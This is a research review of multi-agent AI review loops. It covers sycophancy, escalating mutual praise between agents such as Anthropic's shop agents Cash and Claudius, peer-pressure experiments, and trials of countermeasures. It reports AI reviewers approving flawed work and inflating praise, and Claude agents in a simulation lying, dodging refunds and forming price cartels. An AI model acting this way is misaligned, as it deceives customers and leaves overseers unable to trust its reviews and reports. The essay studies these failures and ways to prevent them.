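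Cash may not have caused the fall in discounts. Claudius had better prompts and could now see what it had paid for each item, and Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of haggling. The business started to make money, but Anthropic suspects it did so despite Cash.

### "Eternal transcendence"

Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night. In the published excerpt, Cash declares "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and celebrates an "ultimate final achievement". It claims that the business went from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline" across four continents in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius replies that this is "the absolute pinnacle of achievement", repeats Cash's phrases as honours it has received, and lists 27 notes documenting the journey.

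The agents praised each other far more than the results supported. The $527, if real, was a decent sum for a small shop, but it didn't justify talk of an infinite pipeline. Each agent also treated the other's praise as further evidence of success. Claudius listed Cash's recognition among the achievements, which gave the agents more to celebrate in the next message although the shop had sold nothing more.

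Anthropic reports that this happened "sometimes" and publishes only part of one exchange, so we don't know how often it happened. Anthropic also doesn't connect these nights to particular decisions, so we don't know whether Cash approved more requests after a night of celebration. The language resembles the bliss state, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the agents were running on Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 4.5 at the time.

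Another episode is closer to a failure of review. An employee asked Claudius to agree a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered months later. Cash called the idea "Brilliant!" and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Neither agent noticed a problem until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Cash then cancelled the plan and apologised.

The praise was clearly undeserved, because the contract would have been illegal. But a model that overlooked the law would have made the same mistake even in a neutral tone. Anthropic points out that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. Cash changed its verdict as soon as someone supplied the missing fact, which suggests that a gap in knowledge was a bigger problem than sycophancy.

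### How the manager gave way

Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, gave a fuller account in a 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Reality*. They said they had added a manager, Cash, because Claudius behaved like a helpful assistant, which meant saying yes when customers asked for something free. So they prompted Cash very strongly to put profit first.

According to Backlund, Cash would start out as a tough manager watching the margins. Claudius would then say that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Cash would agree to make an exception. The two would keep talking until they largely agreed.

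These exceptions were different from the overnight celebrations. Claudius gave a reason for each one, and some may have been justified. But Cash usually heard about the customer only from Claudius, so it couldn't easily check those reasons. An AI reviewer is in a similar position when it raises a paper's score after a confident rebuttal with no new evidence.

Petersson's hypothesis is that the models are still helpful assistants underneath, whatever the prompt tells them to be. When they talk for hours, their own messages fill the context and crowd out information from the outside world, and their trained helpfulness takes over again. This would account for both the lost strictness and the strange language, but Andon has not published an experiment that tests it. A simple test would be to clear the agents' conversation every hour while keeping the sales records, and see whether Cash stayed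 strict for longer.

An earlier case shows that an agent can start to behave irrationally without a partner to encourage it. In Vending-Bench, Andon's simulated vending business, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up and announced that it had closed the business, but the simulation kept charging $2 a day for the machine's location. The model reported the charge to the FBI as cybercrime. When nobody answered, its messages became more urgent and existential, with passages in capitals. The tone escalated much as it did between Cash and Claudius, except that this agent was alone and alarmed. This fits the idea that too little contact with the outside world is part of the problem, though the case involved a much older model.

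Andon's founders skimmed the logs or occasionally had models read them, and Backlund thought they had probably missed things. They once sorted the messages by meaning and found a distinct cluster that a language model labelled as religious and existential. This confirms that the overnight exchange wasn't a one-off, but they didn't say how large the cluster was.

### What helped in the shop

Anthropic found that making Claudius follow procedures was among the most effective changes. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The check brought in facts from outside the conversation, which a second copy of the same model could not provide by giving its opinion.

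More forceful prompting eventually stopped most of Cash's nightly rambling and reduced Claudius's unwise discounts. Separate roles may also have helped. Clothius, an agent that designed T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, made a profit on many of its products, and Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of work between Clothius and Claudius. None of these changes was tested against a control group, and several happened during the same months.

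By the time of the podcast interview, the agents were running on a newer Sonnet model and had divided the work between themselves. Cash handled new projects, such as a mystery box for customers, and Claudius handled daily requests. Claudius also quoted prices that were too low less often, so it needed a strict manager less.

The agents now also quarrelled. In one case, Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would handle the purchase itself. Claudius had already begun the checkout and did not see the message until after paying. Cash replied that Claudius had ignored its orders for the third time and that they would need to talk about Claudius's job.

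The quarrel is welcome evidence that the two agents no longer agree about everything, but they argued about who should place an order, not whether the order was a good idea. Agents that argue about procedure can still approve each other's poor work. Backlund also said that Andon had done too little to explore how to combine agents, so its view of the newer models is based on watching them work.

Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense without flattering each other. The interview discusses Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of the simulation, in which Claude lied, avoided paying refunds and took part in price cartels. Claude agents in business are therefore not always as generous as Claudius and Cash were.

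### Transcripts from other developers' models

In early 2026, a post called *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reported similar conversations with models from several companies. Two copies of each model talked for 30 turns, starting from one of five open-ended prompts. The models drifted in quite different directions. GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures, and two copies spent one conversation drafting successive versions of a career "Growth Contract." When asked to talk about climbing, they ended up repeating "Grades are local."

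Two copies of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, sometimes got stuck exchanging compliments. One wished that "the harbor of our conversation" would remain a place of calm, the other called this "a beautiful farewell" and offered its own version, and the first began again. The praise was not growing, although repetition like this can look like escalation in a short excerpt.

Grok's conversations were more like the celebrations in Anthropic's shop. In one test, one of two copies of Grok played a bored office worker who wanted help with a spreadsheet. Several turns later, the copies were congratulating each other in capitals on fantasy football results and on beating a difficult video game boss. Like Cash and Claudius, they were celebrating results they had made up.

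Pairing different models did not prevent this. Claude Sonnet and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant in its honour and performed a ritual. Claude then observed that they were repeating and amplifying their own outputs, and suggested stopping. Grok agreed and praised the diagnosis, but the two kept talking, exchanging wave symbols.

Another test used a group of agents, with prompts adapted from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After about 20 turns, the Claude agents were discussing consciousness and congratulating themselves on having built "a small monument to the cosmos". This suggests that the drift can happen among more than two agents, although it was a single small test.

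The comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* give reasons for caution. One reader suspected that some of the Claude Opus 4.5 conversations had used a different system prompt from the one reported, because the instances seemed to know immediately that they were both AI. In reply to another of this reader's points, the author said they had not run many conversations. Another reader tried GPT-4o and got long, dull plans for consulting stakeholders in education, with each copy expanding on the other's list.

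*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studied the drift more systematically. The researchers ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between copies of one model and others between different models. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar messages lie close together. Copies of the same model tended to finish in their own region, even when they were not assigned opposing sides.

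The main measure of this is weaker evidence than it seems. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final messages by the spread of one model's own final messages, and Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the distance between the two groups includes the spread within each, so the score can never be below 1. Two models with identical distributions of endings would score 2, and four of the eight reported scores are lower than that. The repeated runs are better evidence because they reached similar endings.

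When different models debated, they became more alike, but some changed more than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. The tone of a review pipeline may therefore depend on which model has the stronger habits, and a critical reviewer might make a writer more critical as easily as an effusive writer makes a reviewer effusive. Ko and Geiping did not measure praise, but they mention that the bliss state may arise because each model returns a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies.

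A prompt can redirect these habits without removing them. In the blog post's tests, GPT-5.2 received nine prohibitions, including bans on designing frameworks and creating decision trees. The conversation began naturally, but by turn 22 the model was offering a menu of options that led to different ten-minute tasks. With the same prohibitions and an instruction to discuss climbing, it stayed on the subject in all three runs, though it analysed each slip of the foot as an engineer would diagnose a fault.

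## What could make praise compound: training, model internals and feedback

A reviewer's verdicts grow more inflated only if something in the exchange pushes each one above the last. The overnight messages between Cash and Claudius suggest that a partner's praise could do this, but a transcript can't show what caused the next message. The most detailed experiment on how models' verdicts influence another model uses test questions, so its findings only partly apply to praise.

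### Yielding to a consensus

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 400 humanities questions that it could answer correctly with more than 80% probability. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of training on human approval.) Llama read short arguments for the same wrong answer from a "jury" of three other small models, then answered without discussion.

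| How the wrong answer arrived | Correct answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Three unnamed arguments in a user message | 36% |
| One user insisting on the answer | 44% |
| Three named models in a user message, plus a statement that all agreed | 76% |
| Three unnamed arguments in a user message, plus a statement that all agreed | 81% |
| Three named models in Llama's own earlier turns, plus the statement | 98% |
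| Three named models in the output of a tool, plus the statement | 98% |

Stating that all three agreed made a large difference, while adding the models' names made none. The channel through which the arguments reached the model also mattered. With a jury of four, three of them wrong, Llama flipped on 13% of questions when the arguments came in a user message, 60% when they appeared in its own turns and 77% when they came from a tool. Deliberately nonsensical arguments from three jurors flipped 30% of answers in a user message and at least 93% through the other two channels.

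Llama resisted best in user messages, the channel Microsoft's sample loop uses, and worst in tool outputs, which a pipeline would use if it called its reviewers as tools.

These rates should be read with some caution. Kumarappan and Mujoo counted an answer as flipped if Llama's internal state just before answering was closer to its typical state for a wrong answer than for the right one. Their prompts ended with the words "The correct answer is (", which forced an immediate choice. Without those words, and with the measure recalibrated, a unanimous jury of four flipped 68% of answers instead of 80%. Results also varied widely between models, and a user message naming three models flipped 87% of Mistral-7B's answers but only 8% of Qwen2.5-7B's.

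Some of the effect may have little to do with peers. A single sentence stating that the correct answer was X, with no jury, flipped 64% of Llama's answers. In their study of training stages, Yao and colleagues found that just mentioning an option swayed models at least half as much as a professor's endorsement did. This pull towards whatever the prompt mentions has no obvious counterpart in a written review.

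### Where the wrong answer takes hold

Activation patching finds where in a model a change happens. Llama processes text in 32 layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Kumarappan and Mujoo ran each question with and without the jury. They then copied the numbers from one layer of the run without the jury into the same layer of the run with it, at the point where the model was about to answer, and let that run finish. If this restored the correct answer, the jury's harmful effect had already occurred by that layer.

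The jury had lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.76. Copying at layers 10 to 12 made no difference, presumably because later layers could still draw on the jury's text. Copying at layer 14 restored 0.29 of the lost probability, copying at layer 16 restored 0.67, and copying at layer 18 or later restored about 97%. The shift to the wrong answer therefore happened between layers 14 and 18, as it did in Mistral-7B. Within these layers, the effect came from attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from elsewhere in the text.

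Another test reset the 100 internal features that the jury had changed most. This lowered the probability of the jury's answer by 22 percentage points but raised the probability of the correct answer by only 3.5 points. Almost all of the drop came from restoring features that the jury had weakened. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure suppresses the model's ordinary reasoning rather than switching on a special mechanism for sycophancy.

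Llama also seemed to respond more to which answers the jurors supported than to their reasons. When one of the three jurors argued for the correct answer instead, the flip rate in a user message fell from 76% to 5%. A juror that stated the correct answer without arguing for it produced 80% to 90% of that effect.

### Pretraining or training on approval?

Base models have learned only to predict text, so they show what a model does before any training on approval. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base version of a model flipped at least as often as the instruction-tuned version on questions that both could answer. For example, when the jury's arguments appeared in Qwen's own turns, the base model flipped on 92% of questions and the tuned one on 38%. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the weakness comes from pretraining and that later training partly corrects it.

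This seems to contradict the view that models learn to agree because people reward agreement, but both could be partly right. In the theoretical model by Shapira and colleagues, approval training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by a factor that grows with the reply's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a base model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and training gives agreeing replies 1.5 times the weight of correcting ones. The rate of agreement rises to 27% (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.8)). A model that never agreed would stay at 0%, so this kind of training can strengthen a habit from pretraining but can't create one.

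Studies disagree on how much preference training increases sycophancy, even for the same model. Yang and colleagues found that it raised the sycophancy of OLMo 3 7B by only 2 to 4 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the same model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training. The studies used different tests, so both results may be correct.

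Preference training also doesn't always involve human approval. In further experiments, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* trained models to prefer one model's replies to another's. The more sycophantic the preferred model was relative to the other, the more sycophantic the trained model became. But human approval can have an indirect influence earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues point out that many of the example replies used in that stage came from leading models that had already been through preference training.

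Yang's study includes a benchmark of social sycophancy, which covers emotional validation of the user and is the study's closest measure to praise. Base models scored between 41% and 53% on it, and fine-tuning on example replies raised the scores to between 75% and 84%. Preference training then changed them by at most 4 points. The examples that most strongly activated the models' internal marker for sycophancy tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun". Models may therefore learn much of their warmth by imitating warm examples.

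The timing of the disagreement also matters. Kumarappan and Mujoo's jury gives its view before Llama answers, while a reviewer that reads a rebuttal has already given its verdict. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, when a user wrote "I think the answer is X" before the model answered, tuned models chose X on 12% to 52% of questions they would otherwise have got right. When the same sentence came after their answer, they switched to X on 61% to 100%. Yao and colleagues trace only the yielding that occurs before an answer to pretraining, so later training may be the main reason a reviewer backs down, even if pretraining explains why it follows a consensus.

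### From consensus to praise

None of this measures praise. Kumarappan and Mujoo list flattery among the things still to test, and their jury never responds to Llama, so the pressure can't build up. Their result applies most directly to a reviewer that sees other reviewers' approvals before giving its own verdict, because "approve" can work like an answer to a question.

It is less relevant to compliments. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* looked for directions in models' internal states that correspond to sycophantic agreement and to praise. The two directions were nearly at right angles, and strengthening one behaviour had little effect on the other. This held in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that yielded to the jury. Making a reviewer resist a consensus might therefore not reduce its flattery. However, the researchers themselves wrote the praise into the example replies, and two behaviours that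 can change separately may still occur together in ordinary conversations.

There is some evidence that praise spreads between models. Ko and Geiping's main measure of drift doesn't single out praise, but they also had a language model rate each message for flattery of the partner or the conversation. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 raised their partners' flattery the most, compared with how much those partners flattered copies of themselves. Models that flattered more when talking to their own copies tended to raise their partners' flattery. Because the ratings are averages over whole conversations, they show that a partner can make a model more flattering but not that the flattery grows as a conversation goes on.

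### A simple feedback model

The following model is an illustration and doesn't come from any experiment. Two models take turns to rate each other's work. Each one's inflation is a constant leniency c plus g times its partner's last inflation:

inflation now = c + g × partner's last inflation

If g is 0, the partner has no influence and inflation stays at c. If g is between 0 and 1, inflation levels off at c ÷ (1 − g). For example, with c = 1, g = 0.5 and a start at zero, it goes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. If g is 1, inflation rises by c every round until it reaches the top of the scale. If g is above 1, each rise is larger than the one before.

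Suppose the work deserves 3 out of 10, which leaves room for 7 points of inflation.

| Values | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 6 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1, g = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.97 | 2.00 |
| c = 1, g = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 (top of scale) |
| c = 0.65, g = 1 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.95 | 3.9 | 6.5 |

Over the first three rounds, the first and last rows differ by at most 0.35 points, which ordinary variation in a reviewer's scores could easily hide. By round 10, one pair of models has levelled off at 2 and the other has reached 6.5. A rise over three rounds therefore shows that inflation is growing, but not whether it will stop.

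Longer runs can also be misleading. Inflation levels off at the top of the scale even when g is 1, and scores can rise and then flatten even when g is 0 if the loop keeps its best-scored draft. Leniency could also grow if the reviewer begins to treat the draft as its own work, as self-attribution bias would predict.

### Measuring the feedback

To estimate g, an experimenter should keep the draft fixed and randomly vary the partner's last score. If the reviewer's average inflation is 1 when the partner's was 0, and 2 when the partner's was 2, then c is 1 and g is 0.5. Without randomisation, a draft that is easy to overrate will raise both models' scores even if neither influences the other. The experimenter should also test several levels of inflation, including high ones, and repeat the test in later rounds.

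For praise in words, the experimenter would also have to subtract the praise that the work deserves. Vennemeyer and colleagues' method for identifying excessive praise had an AUROC of 0.92 against human judgments, compared with 0.70 when they simply asked GPT-5.4 to identify it.

The closest data come from the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues with randomly chosen earlier scores. On one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's score by 0.27 points. When the prompt asked GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion step by step first, the increase was 0.51 points. If these were values of g, inflation from a constant leniency of 1 would grow to about 1.4 or 2.0 and then level off.

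But the simple model may be wrong. Showing GPT-4.1 any earlier score lowered its average score for the summary by 0.43 points, and on a creative-writing task the size of the earlier score hardly mattered. GPT-4.1 may have been reacting mainly to being told that someone had already scored the text, an effect that a single multiplier can't represent. And because the experiment used only low earlier scores, it doesn't show how a reviewer responds to an enthusiastic partner.

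### Three explanations for the feedback

Even a good estimate of g wouldn't explain why one model's praise raises another's. A model might imitate its partner's tone because it has learned to continue text in the same style. It might treat praise as evidence that the work is good. Or earlier agreement might fill so much of its context that little else influences its next reply. Andon Labs conjectured something similar about Cash and Claudius.

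Each explanation predicts a different result if an experimenter changes what the reviewer reads:

| Change | If it imitates tone | If it treats praise as evidence | If agreement crowds the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the partner's latest message in neutral language but keep its score and reasons | Inflation falls | Little change | Little change |
| Say that the partner's score was drawn at random | Little change | Inflation falls | Little change |
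| Remove older rounds but keep the draft and latest message | Little change | Little change | Inflation falls |

More than one explanation may be true, so the best experiment would combine the changes. It would measure both the reviewer's wording and the score it gives, because a model that only imitates tone might write warmer reviews without passing more bad work.

*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) found that when a supplied score raised a reviewer's score, the written reasons often became more positive too. The reviewer may have treated the supplied score as evidence, or it may have chosen its own score first and then found reasons to match. In Kapetanovic's summary test, a warning to ignore earlier scores stopped their size from mattering but didn't reduce the overall drop, so the drop doesn't look like the result of carefully weighing evidence.

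The crowding explanation is the hardest to judge from short experiments. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) compares loops in which new text replaces the old, is added to it or becomes part of a dialogue. Running the same reviewers in all three kinds of loop would show how much the accumulated text matters. Kumarappan and Mujoo ran a similar test on a small scale, repeating the lone user's claim until the message was as long as the jury's. The flip rate rose only from 44% to 45.5%. Repetition within one message therefore had little effect, but models that praise each other overnight fill far more of the context.

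## Trials of ways to keep reviewers critical

Developers can try to make a reviewer stricter without knowing exactly why it is lenient. A good countermeasure makes the reviewer catch more flaws without making it reject sound work much more often. Most of the trials below measured the accuracy of final answers or the number of errors found, so they provide more evidence about agreement and leniency than about escalation. Only Anthropic's account tracked a reviewer's scores over many rounds, and it did so informally.

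### Adversarial roles

The simplest countermeasure is to tell an agent to disagree. Liang, He and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* because models that reflected on their own answers rarely came up with anything new. In each debate, one agent answered a question, and a second had instructions to disagree and give its own answer. After each round, a judge either settled on an answer or let the debate continue, for up to three rounds.

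One question was how many times a small circle revolves when it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. When the model reflected alone, it kept answering 3, the ratio of the circumferences. In the debate, the opposing agent pointed out that travelling around the large circle adds another turn, which gives the correct answer of 4.

On 200 trick questions of this kind, GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 26.0% of the time when it answered directly, 27.5% with self-reflection and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% without debate, so switching to a better model helped more than adding debate.

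In a translation task, Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly they instructed the debaters to disagree. Some pressure to disagree was necessary for good results. But when the prompt required disagreement on every point, the debaters opposed each other 98.8% of the time, and the translations were worse than with a more moderate instruction. The researchers suspect that the debaters were trying to win rather than to find the best translation.

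In a more recent test, *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) had a critic challenge the reviewer instead of the writer. All the agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A main agent wrote code, a reviewer commented on it, and a critic assessed the comments. The main agent edited the code only after the reviewer and critic had exchanged messages for up to five rounds.

Adding a critic to the reviewer worked well on 105 programming problems. The code passed the tests on 87% of them, compared with 77% with no review or with a single reviewer. But when the task was to review 100 real pull requests, adding the critic made the reviews worse, lowering the F1 score from 0.495 to 0.457. F1 combines the share of the agents' comments that matched a human reviewer's with the share of the human's comments that the agents found.

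Two cases in the logs may explain why. In one, the reviewer approved code with a real bug and the critic objected. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review didn't mention the bug. In the other, the critic endorsed all of the reviewer's tentative worries and added a worthless, speculative one of its own.

Qiu and Gill then required the critic to agree, cite specific code that contradicted the review, or state a concern that it could not support with code. If the critic only stated a concern, the reviewer had to find code that confirmed or refuted the bug. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. Qiu and Gill wrote these rules after studying failures on the same pull requests, so the gain may be smaller on other pull requests.

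They also tried the original idea on 500 real software issues, where it raised the share solved from 71.6% to 75.2% but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. On one issue, the critic steered the main agent from a symptom to the underlying cause. On another, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately. The critic did not object that this was outside the request, so the main agent added unnecessary code and the patch failed. A shorter patch written without review had passed.

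Research on people gives another reason to doubt assigned roles. Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that assigned dissent worked less well in groups than sincere dissent. It isn't obvious what sincerity would mean for a language model, but one reasonable equivalent is reaching a different answer before being told to disagree.

Qian's debates on political and social questions give some support to this comparison. Hostile instructions changed the tone of the debates but few of the final choices. When two copies of the same model debated under these instructions, 71.3% of replies showed mild agreement and 12.0% showed mild disagreement. When the two models came from different families, mild disagreement rose to 43.7%. Choosing agents that already disagree may therefore produce more dissent than telling similar agents to argue. However, these questions had no correct answer, so the extra dissent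 may not have been useful.

Other instructions have had mixed results. Yao and colleagues tested a "troublemaker" persona, which brought small gains at best. Wynn and colleagues offered a reward for correct answers, but it did not significantly reduce harmful changes of mind. More forceful prompting, however, eventually stopped most of Seymour Cash's nightly rambling.

### A separate evaluator that uses the product

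An engineer at Anthropic gives the most detailed account of making a reviewer stricter. The engineer wanted Claude to design web pages and build whole applications without human help. When Claude judged its own work, it confidently praised results that a person would find obviously mediocre. The problem was worst in design, which has no equivalent of a software test.

The engineer therefore used separate agents for writing and evaluating. This helped, but the evaluator was still generous. In early runs, it found real faults, then convinced itself they weren't important and approved the work. It also tested applications superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. Even so, the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the writer critical of its own work.

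The engineer wrote four criteria for judging web pages, covering overall design, originality, technical craft and usability. The criteria penalised designs that looked generic or typical of AI. The evaluator's prompt included examples with detailed score breakdowns, which brought the evaluator's judgments closer to the engineer's and reduced drift in its scores between rounds. The evaluator also had a browser tool, so it could use the live page rather than judge a static image.

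For applications, every criterion had a minimum score, and a stage of the work failed if any score fell below its minimum. Before each stage, the writer and evaluator agreed on a list of what the finished work had to do. The list for one stage, building a level editor for games, had 27 items. The engineer also read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong and changed the prompt to correct them. The grading seemed reasonable after several rounds of these changes.

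The main comparison used the task of building a program for making retro video games. Claude Opus 4.5 working alone produced an application that looked fine, but its game characters didn't respond to the controls. The full system cost over 20 times as much and produced a game that the engineer could play. It still had awkward menus and bugs in features that the evaluator hadn't tested thoroughly.

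The engineer later switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and moved the evaluation to the end of the run. In a music production program that took about four hours and cost $124 to build, the evaluator found that the recording button didn't record and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. But the evaluator was an unnecessary expense for tasks the newer model could already do reliably.

This is an engineer's report, not a controlled trial, and the same person tuned the evaluator and judged the results. The full system also had a planner that turned a short request into a detailed specification, so we can't attribute the better game to the evaluator alone. The report also doesn't give separate results for the scored examples, the minimum scores and the browser, so we don't know which mattered most.

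In the web page runs, the evaluator's scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds before levelling off. The later pages were mostly better, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last. These scores may sometimes have been inflated too, but one person's preferences are not enough to establish this.

### Keeping agents apart

Agents that never see each other's answers can't talk each other out of a correct one. Bertalanič and Fortuna, whose findings on confidence appear earlier, also tested whether agents were more accurate when they debated or when they revised alone. In both conditions, each group of ten copies voted on its final answer.

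| Model and test | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after isolated revision | Tokens per problem, debate | Tokens per problem, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 58.8% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 20.7% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 39.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic | 60.7% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Ministral-3-8B, academic | 62.0% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
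| Llama-3.1-8B, academic | 45.0% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Isolated revision was more accurate in all six comparisons, although the two differences for Llama were not statistically significant. It also used less than half as many tokens, because the agents didn't have to read each other's reasoning. Showing each Qwen agent two peers instead of nine cut token use by more than half but left its accuracy on the academic questions at 60.7%.

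Isolation also preserved more correct minority answers. On the academic questions, at least one of the ten Llama agents was right 89.3% of the time after isolated revision, compared with 69.3% after debate. Part of this difference is luck, because ten agents that spread their guesses over four options will often include the right one. But a later check can only select a correct answer if at least one agent still gives it.

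The isolated condition still had ten agents and a vote, so it isn't evidence that one model can correct itself. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested a single agent, giving it more room to work and telling it to check its answer. On the academic questions, a single Qwen agent matched the ten isolated agents at 66.7%, using only 619 tokens. On maths, it scored 43.5%, compared with their 61.0%.

The models were small, except in a check with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, where isolated revision again scored higher (63.0% to 58.6%). All the agents were answering questions rather than reviewing work. The closest equivalent in a review pipeline would be to collect several reviews before any reviewer sees another's.

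### Warnings about peers

In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) let agents communicate but warned them about each other. A simulated user asserted a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters independently judged whether the user was right. Over several rounds, the models then saw each other's one-word verdicts and could change their own.

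The researchers first measured how often each model, working alone, endorsed a user's wrong answer. They then labeled the models from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic" and showed each agent its peers' labels. This raised the accuracy of the majority verdict by 10.5 percentage points. Rankings based on practice discussions also helped, but less.

Kasprova and colleagues found the largest gain, 22 points, in a small Llama model. The group's rate of sycophancy towards the user fell by 8.8 points. When the researchers reused the rankings on 15 new subjects, the majority's accuracy rose by 14 points. The method adds only a few lines to the prompt and requires no changes to the models.

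The experiment's main weakness is that the user was always wrong. An agent that rejected every claim would have scored 100%, so the results can't show whether the warnings also made agents reject correct claims. The explanation of the labels also mentioned "the user's incorrect stance", which may have revealed that the user was wrong. Labels assigned at random came with similar wording and had weaker, more mixed effects, so the hint probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

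A fairer test would make the user right half the time. It would also have to measure deference between agents directly, because these rankings measure deference to users, and a model that readily agrees with users may not readily agree with other models.

### Reviewers from another family

A reviewer from another model family may catch errors that the writer's own model misses. But the benchmark comparisons described earlier showed that different models share many errors, so approvals from two companies' models are not independent.

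*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how much a second model adds. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. The reviewers saw only the work, in a fresh session.

Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The difference was statistically significant, but GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer. On the pieces where the comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, not a significant difference.

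The two reviewers tended to miss the same errors. Working alone, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors (37.3%) and GPT-5.4 found 64 (42.7%). If their chances of finding an error were independent, the pair would find about 64% (0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427), but they found 56.7%.

The results need some caution because the three sets of Claude reviews varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison included the best set. Mixed pairs still did better in other combinations, finding 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, compared with 30.0% to 42.7% for two Claude reviews. The program that matched reviewers' comments to the planted errors may also have missed some of Claude's correct findings, because it worked partly by comparing keywords with Korean descriptions and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

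Using a reviewer from a different model family did not guarantee a better review. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, had a lower F1 than Claude whether or not it saw the original request. Claude did better than all the outside reviewers on code, but they did better on tutorials. Outside reviewers sometimes raised false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge, such as claiming that a feature or tool did not exist.

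In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) tested reviewers of different abilities on 100 olympiad maths problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the solutions and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each one, and Gemini revised the rejected solutions once.

With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as reviewer, the number of correct answers rose from 52 to 64. When Gemini reviewed its own solutions, the number rose to 58, but neither that increase nor the difference between the two reviewers was statistically significant. With Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, the number stayed at 52 while the number of tokens doubled. Because each model family supplied only one reviewer, the trial can't separate the benefit of a different family from the benefit of a more capable reviewer.

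### Hiding the author and earlier verdicts

A blind reviewer isn't shown who wrote the work or what earlier reviewers wrote about it. Leaving out the author's name would remove the labelling effect that Chae and colleagues found. But if a judge favours predictable wording, as Wataoka and colleagues suggest, hiding the name won't remove that preference.

*ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a system for solving open mathematical problems, gives an example of why it may be worth hiding earlier rounds from a critic. On one problem, a critic that remembered the earlier exchange accepted seven intermediate versions of a proof, but a fresh critic rejected them all. Human referees judged the proposed solution incomplete, so the fresh critic was probably right, though we can't tell from one proof how often this happens.

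In Song's experiment, Claude's first review in the session where it had written the work had an F1 of 27.1%, not significantly different from the 28.6% for its review in a fresh session. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly below the fresh review. A fresh session may therefore matter more when a reviewer returns to work it has already assessed. Song also describes an earlier pilot in which later reviewers saw earlier conclusions and merely confirmed them.

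Kapetanovic and colleagues found that low earlier scores usually made models harsher, so hiding earlier scores won't always make a reviewer stricter. But it can make a reviewer less likely to repeat an earlier mistake, as in their test with mislabelled messages.

However, a fresh reviewer can't check whether the writer has dealt with earlier complaints, and it may raise different ones every time. A developer could pass on the earlier complaints to it without the scores or verdicts, or use a fresh reviewer only for final approval.

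Some designs also hide the original request, so that the reviewer judges the work on its own merits. In Song's data, this changed the outside reviewers' F1 by −0.2 to 3.0 points. Song did not test whether these changes were statistically significant. A reviewer that hasn't seen the request can't tell whether the work answers the wrong question.

### Outside checks

A software test or a search of the original source can supply facts that no reviewer has. Models improved their work much more with feedback based on a correct translation or a marking checklist than with their own criticism. In the Anthropic system, the evaluator could find the broken recording button because it used the program.

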